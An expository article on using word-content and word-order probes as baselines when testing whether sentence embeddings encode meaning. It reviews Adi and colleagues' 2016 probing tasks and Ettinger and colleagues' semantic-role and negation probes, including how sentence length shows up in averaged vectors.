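# Word-content and word-order probes as baselines for testing meaning in sentence encoders

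## What a probe measures, and why words and word order confound it

A sentence encoder is a model that turns a sentence of any length into a fixed-length list of numbers, a vector called the sentence embedding. *EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) describes such models as placing texts of similar meaning near one another, which makes the vectors useful for search and clustering. The numbers cannot be interpreted directly, so researchers train a small classifier, or probe, to predict a property of the sentence from the embedding alone. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the embedding presumably carries information about that property.

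A probe for meaning may score well only because the embedding preserves which words the sentence contains and their order, and this is enough to pass the test. Two simpler probes measure this information directly. A word-content probe predicts whether a given word occurs in the sentence, and a word-order probe predicts which of two given words comes first. Researchers have trained both since 2016, and the scores serve as baselines for any claim that an embedding captures meaning.

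### How a sentence becomes one vector

The simplest sentence encoder, a bag-of-words average, takes a fixed vector for each word and averages them. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a simple and common approach that disregards word order. Rearranging the words doesn't change the average because the vectors have the same sum in any order.

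Most current encoders are transformers, neural networks that split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and recompute each token's vector over many layers, mixing in information from other tokens. By the last layer, the vector for "professor" in "the professor helped the student" can differ from its vector in "the student helped the professor". The network still produces one vector per token, and a further step, pooling, reduces these to a single vector.

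Mean pooling averages the token vectors. EmbeddingGemma, a Google model with 308 million parameters, runs the text through 24 layers and averages the resulting vectors of 768 numbers each. Two linear maps then expand the average to 3,072 numbers and reduce it back to 768. When Schechter Vera and colleagues compared ways of pooling, simple ones like this tended to beat pooling with learnable parameters. Unlike the bag-of-words average, which is the mean of fixed word vectors, mean pooling can retain traces of word order, because a transformer's token vectors depend on the neighbouring words.

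Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's vector. It suits causal language models, in which each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Rastogi (2026) notes in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* that only the last position's vector in such a model depends on the whole input, and that the embedding model Qwen3 Embedding uses that vector. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) likewise used the vector of the closing full stop to study the causal models GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*

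Pooling can lose information before a probe is applied. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which looks for environmental, social and governance themes in text, notes that mean pooling weights every token equally, which dilutes a signal carried by only a few. In "the student was helped by the professor", the word "by" contributes about one seventh of the average, and it would contribute much less in a long sentence. With last-token pooling, all the information has to pass through one position, and *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) reports that embeddings made this way degrade sharply as the input gets longer.

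### What a score means

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the parts of a probing experiment. A model *f* turns an input *x* into a vector, and a probe *g* predicts a property *z* from that vector. The model is frozen while the probe is trained, so this training cannot add information about *z* to the vector.

The score comes from sentences outside the training set. Adi and colleagues drew their training examples from 150,000 Wikipedia sentences and their test examples from 25,000 others. But using separate sentences is not always enough. If "professor" is the agent of "help" throughout the training data, a probe can memorise the pairing and repeat it on new sentences without using anything else in the embedding. Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, therefore kept certain noun-verb pairings out of training and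 tested on those.

Interpreting a probe's accuracy also requires a baseline. Chance level is the accuracy a classifier can reach while ignoring the embedding, which is 50% when there are two equally common answers. When Adi and colleagues sorted sentences into eight classes by length, always choosing the most common class gave 20.1%. Belinkov gives the hypothetical example of a probe that scores 87.8, which can't be judged high or low without a comparison. That comparison might be the majority class, the same probe on a simpler representation or on a network with random weights, or human performance as a higher reference point.

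Even a score well above the right floor shows only that this kind of probe can extract the property from these vectors. As Belinkov stresses, the encoder itself may not use the property. Low scores are harder to interpret. Adi and colleagues assumed that if no classifier can learn to predict a property from the embedding, the embedding does not encode it, or not in a useful way. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting benchmark questions that leaked into a model's training data, makes the more cautious claim that a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the point where the researcher took the vectors.

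### Four sentences about a professor and a student

A surface variable is a property that anyone can read off a sentence without understanding it, such as which words occur, their order, or the sentence's length. The meaning of "The dog chased the girl", an example from Ettinger and colleagues, is that a chasing took place, a dog did it, and a girl was chased. Linguists call the parts played by the dog and the girl semantic roles; the dog is the agent and the girl is the patient. Composition is the derivation of a sentence's meaning from its words and their arrangement. It lets English speakers understand sentences that nobody has uttered before, such as the same paper's example about a turquoise giraffe reciting a sonnet.

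Semantic roles make a good test of composition because a speaker can change them while keeping either the same words or the same noun order. One example, also from Ettinger and colleagues, is "The professor helped the student." Making it passive, swapping the two nouns, or doing both gives three more sentences, for a set of four.

| Sentence | Passive ("was", "by")? | "Professor" before the verb? | Professor is the agent? |
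|---|---|---|---|
| The professor helped the student | No | Yes | Yes |
| The student was helped by the professor | Yes | No | Yes |
| The student helped the professor | No | No | No |
| The professor was helped by the student | Yes | Yes | No |

"The professor helped the student" and "the student helped the professor" contain the same words, but the professor is the agent only in the first. The passive versions of these sentences also share the same words but have different agents. A probe that uses only vocabulary must give the same answer for both sentences in each pair, so it gets two of the four right, which is chance. A probe that uses only word order does no better, because "professor" comes before the verb in both "the professor helped the student" and "the professor was helped by the student", but the professor is the agent only in the active sentence.

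The professor is the agent if the sentence is active and "professor" comes before the verb, or if it is passive and "professor" comes after. This relation is an exclusive or, so the answer is yes when exactly one of the two middle columns is yes. Either column alone gives zero bits of information about the role, but the two together determine it.

Other researchers have used the same contrast. In their first experiment, Denning and colleagues took 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" and turned them into passives or reversed them. In neuroscience, *Neural encoding of semantic structures during sentence production* compares "the surfer sees the violinist" with "the surfer is seen by the violinist", which has the same content words in the same order but swaps their roles.

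### Why surface variables come first

If a probe for semantic roles scores 90% on an encoder's embeddings, the data may explain the score. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) point out in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* that anyone who hears the words "chef", "chopped" and "onion" can guess who chopped what. Most clauses in natural text are this predictable, so average accuracy can stay high even if the probe gets "the onion chopped the chef" wrong. Professors and students can each help the other, so the four sentences lack this cue, but someone has to build such a dataset deliberately.

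In SICK, a widely used collection of sentence pairs labeled for entailment and contradiction, checking only for the presence of negation identifies 86.4% of the contradictory pairs. *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks* (Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik, 2016) cites this figure from an earlier analysis.

Even with balanced data, the probe rather than the encoder may be composing the meaning. An embedding might have just two useful numbers, one for whether the sentence contains "by" and one for whether "professor" comes before the verb. Neither number represents who helped whom, but a probe with a hidden layer can learn their exclusive or from its training labels and classify all four sentences correctly. Denning and colleagues describe the equivalent trick for comparing two sentences, which is to judge that they mean the same if their nouns come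 in opposite orders and only one contains "by".

The usual precaution is to keep the probe simple. A linear probe, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, can get at most three of the four sentences right from those two numbers. Ettinger and colleagues favour simple classifiers because, if only a complex one succeeds, it may be reconstructing the role from other information in the embedding. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) makes the same point about probes in general: an arbitrarily flexible probe can produce a positive result because of its own flexibility.

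Using a simple probe does not fully remove the confound, however. Ettinger and colleagues could not use a linear probe because theirs takes the noun and verb in question as extra inputs, and the single hidden layer they chose can in principle compute an exclusive or. An embedding might also contain a third number that already records the combination of "by" and word order, in which case a linear probe would get all four sentences right.

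One could fairly object that English speakers find the agent in much the same way, by combining the construction with word order, as Denning and colleagues say. Four sentences therefore cannot show whether an encoder composes. But the rule that worked for the table fails on some sentences that composition would handle. In "the professor that the student helped was sleeping", "professor" precedes "helped" and there is no "by", so the rule wrongly picks out the professor as the helper.

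In 2016 Ettinger and colleagues warned that a fairly simple order heuristic could solve a task made only of plain actives and passives. They called for sentences with relative clauses because these make linear order and adjacency misleading. The second experiment by Denning and colleagues uses twelve constructions, chosen so that no single trick works across all of them, and tests each classifier on two constructions it was not trained on.

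Word-content and word-order scores on the same embeddings show how much information about words and their order was available to a role probe. If both scores are high, the role probe could score well by working out the roles from the words and their order, even if the embedding doesn't encode roles directly. A high role score with a low word-order score would suggest that the embedding encodes who did what without preserving the wording, provided the data contain no lexical cues.

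A probe's failure is also ambiguous. When a role probe performs at chance, the encoder may have preserved the words and their order without combining them. It may instead have lost the order, giving "the professor helped the student" and "the student helped the professor" nearly the same embedding. Or pooling may have diluted "by" so much that it can't be recovered. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the role probe alone, but they often can if they also run word-content and word-order probes. The failure suggests a problem with composition only if both of those probes succeed, and even then a different probe might have found the role.

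The bag-of-words average is a natural control because it gives "the professor helped the student" and "the student helped the professor" the same vector, so no probe can separate them. If a probe on this average still beats chance on a task that requires word order, the dataset must contain lexical cues. Ettinger and colleagues use the average to check for such cues.

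## The first word-content and word-order probes (Adi and colleagues, 2016)

Adi and colleagues tested whether a probe could tell which of two words came first in a sentence, given only a bag-of-words average. The probe was right up to 70% of the time, although the average contains no word order and guessing would give 50%. Two further experiments explained the extra 20 points and showed that 50% is the wrong baseline for a word-order probe on ordinary text.

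### Length, content and order as prediction tasks

Adi and colleagues chose length, word content and word order because they are arguably the most basic characteristics of any sequence. They built all three tasks from 200,000 Wikipedia sentences in the text they had used to train their own encoders. They did this to test each encoder on what were presumably its best embeddings, so scores on unfamiliar text could be lower. Every probe was a neural network with one hidden layer, tuned separately for each task.

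In the length task, the probe receives only the sentence embedding and assigns it to one of eight length bins. The shortest bin covers 5 to 8 words, the longest covers 34 to 70, and the six in between span four or five words each. The shortest bin is the most common, and always guessing it gives the baseline accuracy of 20.1%.

The word-content probe receives the sentence embedding concatenated with the vector of the word in question. A positive example for "The professor helped the student" might use the vector for "helped", while a negative example uses a word absent from the sentence. Adi and colleagues drew each negative from the words that serve as positives for some other sentence, because drawing them at random from the whole corpus tended to make probes memorise words as positive or negative, whatever the sentence. If "harvest" appears in training only as a negative, a probe can learn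 to answer no whenever the input word is "harvest". If it appears with both labels, the probe has to relate the word to the sentence embedding.

This rule does not balance the labels for each word. "The" occurs in most English sentences of any length, so it can rarely serve as a negative example, and a probe could still gain accuracy by always predicting "yes" for it. Training a probe on the word vector alone would measure the size of this gain.

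To test word order, Adi and colleagues chose two words at random from each sentence and gave the probe the sentence embedding and the vectors of both words. They used each pair twice, once in its original order and once flipped, so that the two answers were equally common.

A later version of the word-content task asks which of 1,000 words a sentence contains, so the probe doesn't need a word vector as input. The 2016 probes took word vectors along with the sentence vector, which made it possible to test how well a probe could do without the sentence.

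### The encoders and their scores

The simplest encoder averaged word2vec vectors, which a small network learns by predicting each word's neighbours. Adi and colleagues trained these vectors in five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 numbers each, and compared the averages with LSTM autoencoders of the same sizes. An LSTM is a network that reads a sentence one word at a time and updates an internal vector after each word. In an autoencoder, the encoder LSTM's final vector is the sentence embedding, and a second LSTM, the decoder, is trained to regenerate the sentence from it. Only the encoder is used after training.

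Adi and colleagues also tested skip-thought, a published model trained to predict the sentences before and after the one it encodes. Its embeddings have 4,800 numbers and it was trained on different text, so they call a direct comparison with the other two models "unfair".

| Encoder | Length | Word content | Word order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.1% | 50% | 50% |
| Averaged word2vec | 45–65% | Best at low dimensions, well above the LSTM | Up to 70% |
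| LSTM autoencoder | 82–87% with enough dimensions | Peaks at 750 dimensions | 91% at 1,000 dimensions |
| Skip-thought | 82.1% | 79.7% | 81.1% |

The averages did best on word content. They beat the LSTMs by a wide margin at 100 and 300 dimensions, although their scores dropped at larger sizes. Content accuracy fell roughly linearly for all the encoders as sentences got longer. For an average, this happens because each word contributes less to the vector as more words are pooled. Smaller LSTMs seemed to lose accuracy more slowly than larger ones.

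High length scores are less surprising for an autoencoder, since its decoder has to stop in the right place. Length is also encoded in the embeddings of SONAR, a much newer text autoencoder. *SPARTA* (2025) found that one of SONAR's 768 dimensions correlates with the number of tokens at −0.956 across 790 texts, compared with an average absolute correlation of 0.20 for randomly chosen dimensions. *SPARTA* warns that texts with similar meanings but different lengths might look less alike as a result.

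### Where the 70% comes from

The word-order probe can learn some regularities of natural word order from the two word vectors in its input. For example, "the" usually precedes a noun from the same sentence, and a subject pronoun usually precedes a verb. To measure how much this helps, Adi and colleagues trained and tested the probe on the two words alone, without the sentence embedding. Accuracy fell only about 3 points below the score for averaged word vectors, so the probe reached roughly 67% from the word pair alone. The LSTM's score dropped significantly, so its embeddings contained order information that the word pair did not.

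The last 3 points probably reflect regularities that involve a third word. With the pair "chef" and "praised", the chef who praises comes first in an active sentence, but the word "by" makes a passive more likely, and so makes "praised" more likely to come first. An average can indicate that "by" is present, but not where it is. Adi and colleagues offer an explanation of this general kind, that order patterns correlate with the occurrence of specific words.

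Independent work shows that two words' vectors can often predict their order. *Frozen Binomials on the Web* (2020) studied pairs joined as in "bread and butter" in Reddit posts. A logistic model given only the difference between the two words' vectors predicted which came first with 70% to 85% accuracy, depending on the forum, and with 80% to 100% accuracy for pairs with a fixed conventional order. The model learns a single direction in the word-vector space, and words further along it tend to come earlier. The higher accuracy is unsurprising because these pairs are more conventional than two words picked at random from a Wikipedia sentence.

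A language model given the whole bag of words can do more. In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021), the language model GPT-2 guessed an order for the words of each test sentence in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. When tested on these reconstructed sentences, BERT models fine-tuned on normal text kept at least 95% of their accuracy on the entailment tasks and 97% on the similarity tasks. This suggests that most of the word order needed for such benchmarks is predictable from the words. The figures do not measure how often GPT-2 recovered the original order, because a wrong order may leave the answer unchanged. GPT-2 could also only guess the order of a sentence like "the professor helped the student", where the reverse is just as plausible.

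For the second check, Adi and colleagues randomly shuffled the words of every sentence and repeated all three tasks without retraining the encoders. Shuffling didn't change the averages, so their length and content scores stayed the same, but their word-order score fell from 70% to chance. This check is more decisive than the first. The sentence vectors were the same and only the regularity of the text was removed, so the 70% must have come from that regularity.

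The LSTM autoencoders performed almost as well on shuffled text as on natural sentences in all three tasks, with a small but consistent drop on word order. Adi and colleagues point out that the drop may occur because the encoder relies on natural order to some extent, or because the task is harder when the two words no longer offer a clue to their order. They conclude that the autoencoder is mostly a general-purpose encoder of sequences.

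Skip-thought lost more accuracy. Its word-order score fell from 81.1% to 76.5%, though the loss of the word-pair clue could explain that drop. The fall in its length score, from 82.1% to 68.2%, is better evidence, because knowing which words usually precede others doesn't help in counting words. Its word-content score also fell, from 79.7% to 76.4%. Skip-thought evidently depends on text being in its usual order, perhaps because its training task, predicting neighbouring sentences, did little to prepare it for any other order.

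Shuffled text is useful for measuring order because its true baseline is 50%. Skip-thought's 76.5% is 26.5 points above that, all due to the embedding. On natural text, its 81.1% is only about 14 points above the 67% that word pairs reached, though that 67% came from word2vec vectors, and skip-thought's own word vectors might give a somewhat different figure. The lead is smaller on natural text because the word pair and the embedding often give the same answer, and all of those cases are counted toward the word pair.

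A word-order probe can score 70% on natural sentences even when the embedding contains no information about order and the two answers are balanced, as they were in Adi and colleagues' study. Anyone using word order as a baseline for meaning therefore needs to run the probe without the sentence, or on shuffled sentences, before treating its accuracy as evidence about the encoder.

### Sentence length in the norm of an average

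The probe was also surprisingly good at predicting sentence length from averaged word vectors. It scored 45% to 65%, against a baseline of 20.1%, even though dividing by the number of words should remove information about length. Adi and colleagues attributed this to the norm of the average (its geometric length as a vector) and used the central limit theorem to explain why the norm is related to sentence length. The core of this argument can be made using only the expected squared norm.

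Call the word vectors **w**₁ to **w**ₙ and their average **s**. Assume that they are independent, that their distribution is centred on zero, and that the expected squared norm of each is σ². Multiplying out the squared norm of the average gives

‖**s**‖² = (1/*n*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ **w**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ

This sum has *n*² dot products. In *n* of them a vector meets itself, and each of these has the expected value σ². The others multiply two independent vectors, so their expected value is the dot product of two zero means, which is zero. What remains is

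E‖**s**‖² = (1/*n*²) · *n*σ² = σ²/*n*

The norm therefore shrinks roughly as one over the square root of *n*. Word vectors point in different directions, so they partly cancel, and they cancel more completely when there are more of them.

A probe can use the norm to predict sentence length only if sentences of equal length have similar norms. In an idealised case, with 300 independent, normally distributed coordinates, the squared norm typically differs from its expected value by about 8%. Going from 8 words to 12 reduces the expected value by a third, which is easy to detect, but going from 28 to 32 reduces it by only an eighth, and neighbouring length bins begin to overlap. Real sentences depart from this idealised case because related words tend to occur together and have similar vectors, so they cancel less.

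Nor do real word vectors centre on zero. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found that every set they tested has a large common component, the mean vector **μ**. For 300-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia with the same skip-gram method that Adi and colleagues used, the average norm was 2.32 and the norm of **μ** was 1.25. The common component doesn't cancel, so the formula becomes

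E‖**s**‖² = ‖**μ**‖² + (σ² − ‖**μ**‖²)/*n*

Substituting those figures, with σ ≈ 2.32, gives the values below. The last column is the approximate cosine between the average and **μ**, which would be 1 if they pointed in the same direction.

| Words in the sentence | Norm if vectors centre on zero | Norm with the common component | Cosine with **μ** |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.04 | 1.53 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 1.39 | 0.90 |
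| 20 | 0.52 | 1.32 | 0.94 |
| 40 | 0.37 | 1.29 | 0.97 |

With zero-centred word vectors, the norm halves when the number of words quadruples. With the common component, the norm soon levels off near 1.25 and is little help in estimating the length of long sentences. The exact numbers would differ in running text, where frequent words count for more than in an average over the vocabulary.

The cosine column points to a second source of length information. As a sentence gets longer, its average turns towards **μ**, and rescaling every embedding to the same norm doesn't remove this change of direction. A final full stop, if the encoder includes it, would also make the direction depend on length, because its share of the average is 1/*n*.

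Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, separated norm from direction experimentally, using averages of GloVe vectors, another standard set of word vectors. Longer sentences did have smaller norms, with a correlation of −0.38 for the ordinary norm and −0.73 for the sum of absolute coordinates. They then trained length probes on altered embeddings and scored them by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The intact averages scored 0.948. Randomising each vector's norm but keeping its direction lowered the score only slightly, to 0.938. When they kept the norm and randomised the direction, the score was only 0.548.

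So the norm carries some length information, as the derivation predicts, but for GloVe averages most of the length information the probe used was in the vector's direction. Klubička and Kelleher used six length bins and a different dataset, and the balance may differ for word2vec, but the norm can't be the whole explanation.

*Analysis of Bag-of-n-grams Representation's Properties Based on Textual Reconstruction* (2018) reran the length task and got 66% for a bag of single words and 90% for a recurrent encoder. In that paper, however, the norm generally grew with sentence length. The same algebra predicts this for vectors that are summed instead of averaged, since the expected squared norm of a sum is *n*σ². A probe can learn the relation between norm and length whether the norm grows or shrinks.

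Length affects the direction of current transformer embeddings too. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, scaled embeddings of Reddit comments to norm 1 and measured each one's cosine with the average direction of the corpus. This cosine correlated with the logarithm of comment length at 0.52 for the encoder DeBERTa and 0.60 for BGE. They also cut the same 20,000 comments to various lengths. Increasing the length from 10 words to 150 raised the average cosine between comments from 0.904 to 0.968 under DeBERTa and from 0.452 to 0.612 under BGE. Under a third encoder, mpnet, the average stayed between 0.125 and 0.151, so the effect depends on the model.

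This can produce false findings about content. An earlier study by Liu used DeBERTa embeddings to argue that conservative Reddit users, unlike liberal ones, began to write more alike after late 2022. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, the replacements reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups.

### Decoder quality and what the encoder keeps

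Researchers who train an autoencoder often judge it by how well the decoder rebuilds the input. The usual measure is BLEU, a machine-translation score that rewards word sequences shared with a reference text, here the original sentence. Probes would be less necessary if BLEU were a good proxy for embedding quality.

Adi and colleagues found only a loose connection between BLEU and probe accuracy. BLEU kept rising from 300 to 1,000 dimensions, but length accuracy stayed about level, and word-content accuracy peaked at 750 dimensions and then fell at 1,000. They hypothesize that a larger decoder becomes a better language model and can fill in likely words itself, so the encoder no longer needs to preserve them as accurately.

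On shuffled sentences, the 1,000-dimensional autoencoder's BLEU score fell from 32.5 to 8.2, but the probes still predicted length, content and order almost as well as before. The embeddings had kept the information, but the decoder could not write out sentences that did not resemble English. Adi and colleagues therefore judged BLEU a poor way to choose between encoders.

Cífka and Bojar (2018), in *Are BLEU and Meaning Representation in Opposition?*, found that translation models with higher BLEU scores tended to produce sentence embeddings that did worse on other tasks. They trained networks to translate English into Czech or German and tested the English sentence embeddings on classification, similarity and paraphrase tasks. Among the Czech models, most of these measures correlated negatively with BLEU, at −0.57 on average. The pattern was weaker among the German models. One Czech model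 with a BLEU of 18.4 averaged 70.0% on ten classification tasks, while another with a BLEU of 5.4 averaged 73.0%. A plain average of GloVe vectors reached 75.8%, more than any translation encoder.

Cífka and Bojar speculate that a network that can follow the source superficially will use its capacity to reproduce the target's exact words. The cause is uncertain, because their tasks are much coarser than the three probes and the number of separate summaries each model made of the sentence varied with BLEU. Both studies still give reason to measure an embedding directly, however well its decoder performs.

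### What the three tasks leave out

The tasks measure how well an embedding preserves three surface properties of a sentence (length, word content and word order), and Adi and colleagues stated that they do not test generalisation about syntax or meaning. The tasks are not tied to any application, though Adi and colleagues thought length and order would probably help with parsing, and word content with text classification. They acknowledged that results from a few encoders and one corpus might not hold for others, but considered Wikipedia representative of English for these three properties.

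A single accuracy score can also hide much variation. In a follow-up, *Analysis of sentence embedding models using prediction tasks in natural language processing*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the results and reported that word frequency and the distance between words affect how well encoders capture content and order. The same encoder might therefore score differently on two test sets with different mixtures of common and rare words, or of near and distant pairs. A word-order score measured on Wikipedia sentences is a doubtful baseline for short constructed sentences about professors and students. Ettinger and colleagues instead ran content and order probes on the same kind of generated sentences as their tests of meaning.

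## Semantic roles and negation tested beside word probes (Ettinger and colleagues, 2016 to 2018)

Ettinger and colleagues built probes to test whether sentence embeddings capture who did what to whom and which verb a sentence negates. They also trained word-content and word-order probes on the same kinds of input. The clearest result came from InferSent, an encoder trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A probe on its embeddings predicted with 86.4% accuracy whether a noun came before a verb, but a probe for whether the noun was the verb's agent scored 50.1%, about the same as guessing.

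### The 2016 pilot

In her doctoral dissertation, *Relating Lexical and Syntactic Processes in Language*, Ettinger (2018) traces the method to neuroscience. In the study that inspired it, researchers recorded the brain activity of people reading sentences like "the dog chased the cat", then trained classifiers to identify the agent and the patient from the recordings. The same approach works for sentence embeddings.

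Ettinger and colleagues first tried it in 2016 on skip-thought and on two bag-of-words averages, one of GloVe vectors and one of Paragram vectors, which are trained on paraphrases. The probe was a logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained on 1,000 sentences and tested on 500.

| Task | GloVe average | Paragram average | Skip-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "school" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
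| Contains a human noun | 99.9% | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| "School" is the agent | 47.98% | 48.57% | 91.15% |

The human nouns in the test sentences did not appear in training, so the probe had to generalise from some human nouns to others. Averaged word vectors can support this without composition, because a word's vector already reflects the kind of thing the word refers to.

Only the agent task involves composition. Every sentence contained "school", as agent or patient, and the sentences varied only between active and passive. Both averages scored within one standard error of 50% (about 2.2 points for 500 sentences), so vocabulary alone did not predict the answer. Skip-thought scored 91.15%, but word-order heuristics can largely solve the task when sentences are this simple.

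A linear probe can't combine word order with the presence of "by", but it can still identify the agent if the embedding preserves short strings. "By the school" marks an agent, and "the school was" marks a patient. In the remaining sentences, "school" is the agent if it comes first. A weighted sum of these three cues classifies every sentence correctly, although none of the cues is a general representation of who did what.

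Ettinger abandoned tasks about one fixed word because, after extensive testing, she found it too difficult to keep phrases such as "recommended by the professor" from serving as cues.

### Sentences generated from their meanings

The 2018 study varied the probed words from item to item, as Adi and colleagues had done. A role probe receives a sentence embedding, a noun and a verb, and predicts whether the noun is the verb's agent. For "the professor helped the student", the answer is yes for "professor" and "help" but no for "student" and "help".

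A linear probe cannot tell whether a noun is the agent of a verb in a given sentence. It adds together separate scores for the sentence, the noun and the verb, and answers yes if the total passes a threshold. It would have to score "professor" higher than "student" to get "the professor helped the student" right, but lower to get "the student helped the professor" right, and a word's score is the same in both cases. Ettinger and colleagues therefore used a network with one hidden layer.

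Ettinger and colleagues represented each probe word as a one-hot vector, which is all zeros except for a 1 in the position assigned to that word. Adi and colleagues had used the encoder's own word vectors, but those vectors differ in type and size between encoders. When Ettinger and colleagues repeated the earlier word-content task, accuracy was almost the same with both kinds of input.

One-hot vectors contain no information about a word beyond its identity, so the probe has to learn from examples how embeddings encode each word. Every probe word must therefore occur in the training data. To make this learning easier, the study used only 14 noun and verb lemmas (dictionary forms, such as "help" for "helped" and "helping").

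Even this small vocabulary yields thousands of sentences. The generator starts from a partial description of an event, such as one with a lawyer as the agent of "recommend", and can either require or forbid that event. It fills in the rest by going through the available words and grammatical options, then uses a fixed set of rules to turn the completed description into a sentence. Since the description specifies the agent, patient and negation, every sentence comes with correct labels.

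*CompEval Generation System* (Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues, 2018), the documentation for the code, lists the options for verbs and nouns. A verb can be active or passive, past or present, simple or progressive, and positive or negative. A noun can be singular or plural, and can have a relative clause, as in "the scientist that the professors met is dancing". In the experiments, no sentence had more than one relative clause, which kept the sentences reasonably similar to those the encoders would have been trained on.

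The 2016 paper gives an example of a misleading relative clause: "the school that hired the professor recommended the researcher". Here "professor" comes directly before "recommended", but the school did the recommending. A probe can't rely on plausibility either, because all the nouns refer to people and any of them can go with any verb.

In the negation task, each sentence has two verbs and one negation, and the probe predicts whether a given verb is negated. In "the professor is not actually helping the student who is totally sleeping", "help" is negated and "sleep" is not. The generator inserted a varying number of adverbs before both verbs so that the probe could not solve the task just by detecting which verb is next to "not".

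In the role task, Ettinger and colleagues also kept a set of noun-verb pairs out of training to prevent memorisation. In the negation task, they kept out a set of adverbs, so the words between "not" and the verb were new at test time.

A stricter split would hold out a noun in a particular role. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) holds out seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects, so "professor", for instance, never appears as a subject in the training sentences. A model that rebuilds sentence embeddings from words paired with their roles still worked on the unseen combinations. However, the sentences all follow subject-verb-object order, so the result does not separate role from position.

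Because even a careful split can leave cues in the data, Ettinger and colleagues tested whether the probe words alone predicted the answer by replacing each sentence embedding with a random vector. This would have exposed the regularity that gave Adi and colleagues about 67% accuracy from word pairs alone on Wikipedia. Ettinger and colleagues also ran the reverse check, keeping the real embeddings and replacing the probe words with random vectors. Accuracy was at chance on every task in both checks.

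Testing a bag-of-words average can reveal a cue that depends on the probe words together with the sentence's other words. Ettinger and colleagues adopted this check because Adi and colleagues had found that averages scored 70% on word order. They treated a score above chance as a reason to revise the data.

### Word content and word order in the same form

The surface tasks used the same kinds of sentences and probe words as the tests of meaning. Each of the five tasks had 4,000 training items and 1,000 test items, and the probe's architecture was fixed.

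| Task | Probe words | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Content1Probe | A verb | Whether the verb occurs in the sentence |
| Content2Probe | A noun and a verb | Whether both occur |
| Order | A noun and a verb that both occur | Whether the noun comes before the verb |
| SemRole | A noun and a verb that both occur | Whether the noun is the verb's agent |
| Negation | A verb that occurs | Whether the verb is negated |

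Order and SemRole take the same kind of input and differ only in the label. If an encoder does well on Order and badly on SemRole, the difference can't be due to a smaller training set, a weaker probe or an unfamiliar way of identifying the words. Content1Probe is matched to Negation in the same way, since both tasks concern a single verb.

### Five encoders compared

The bag-of-words model (BOW) averages word2vec vectors. SDAE is an LSTM autoencoder that learns to reconstruct sentences after some of their words are dropped or swapped. ST-UNI is a version of skip-thought that reads each sentence forwards, while ST-BI joins a forward and a backward encoding of 1,200 numbers each.

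InferSent runs LSTMs over the sentence in both directions and keeps the largest value in each dimension across all positions (max pooling). It was trained on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled for entailment. All five encoders produced embeddings with 2,400 dimensions.

| Encoder | Content1Probe | Negation | Content2Probe | Order | SemRole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOW | 100.0% | 50.9% | 97.1% | 55.0% | 51.3% |
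| SDAE | 100.0% | 99.0% | 79.8% | 92.9% | 63.7% |
| ST-UNI | 100.0% | 96.6% | 88.1% | 93.2% | 62.3% |
| ST-BI | 96.6% | 74.7% | 79.4% | 88.7% | 63.2% |
| InferSent | 100.0% | 97.2% | 70.1% | 86.4% | 50.1% |

BOW is nearly perfect on the word content task and close to 50% on all the others. Knowing which words a sentence contains therefore gives almost no help in identifying its semantic roles or negation, so the other encoders' scores on those tasks must come from more than vocabulary.

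SDAE's embeddings preserve word order much better than BOW's but score 17 points lower on two-word content. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that sequence encoders give up some detail about words in favour of other information. SDAE scores highest on negation, at 99.0%, but only 63.7% on semantic roles.

ST-UNI's scores are almost the same, though somewhat better on word content. ST-BI is worse than ST-UNI on every task except roles, where the two are about equal. The largest gap is on negation, where ST-UNI scores 96.6% and ST-BI scores 74.7%.

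InferSent scored 86.4% on word order, a task in which the probe has to identify both words to predict whether "professor" comes before "help". This suggests that InferSent's failure on roles did not happen because the probe couldn't find the noun and verb in the embedding, despite the low score on two-word content.

The perfect score on Content1Probe also shows that verbs are easy to detect, so the difficulty of Content2Probe must come from the nouns or from having to check two words together. The order task may be easier because both words are always present, so the probe never has to detect a missing one.

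The probes recovered words and their order from InferSent's embeddings, but not semantic role. One would expect this from an encoder that preserves this information without composing it into a sentence meaning. The weakness is surprising because many researchers expected entailment training to encourage composition. In her dissertation, however, Ettinger considers it highly unlikely that entailment labels alone could teach the full compositional system.

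The surface tasks also revealed a problem with another encoder. Ettinger tested a model that combines words according to the sentence's syntactic structure, and it scored at chance even on these simpler tasks. She concluded that the available code had a bug and left the model out. If she had tested only semantic roles, she might have taken the result as evidence that following the syntax doesn't help.

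### Sampling error and the 55% on word order

With 1,000 test items, the standard error of accuracy from random guessing is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. Guessing would score between 46.9% and 53.1% about 95 times in 100. BOW's 51.3% on roles and 50.9% on negation are well inside this range, as is InferSent's 50.1% on roles.

BOW scores 55.0% on order, which is 3.2 standard errors above 50%. A guesser would stray that far in either direction only about once in 600 tests. Ettinger and colleagues describe BOW as roughly at chance, but in a footnote they attribute the excess to a very slight bias from using only noun-verb pairs. Guessing is so unlikely to produce this score that the order data almost certainly contain a small lexical cue, as they suggest.

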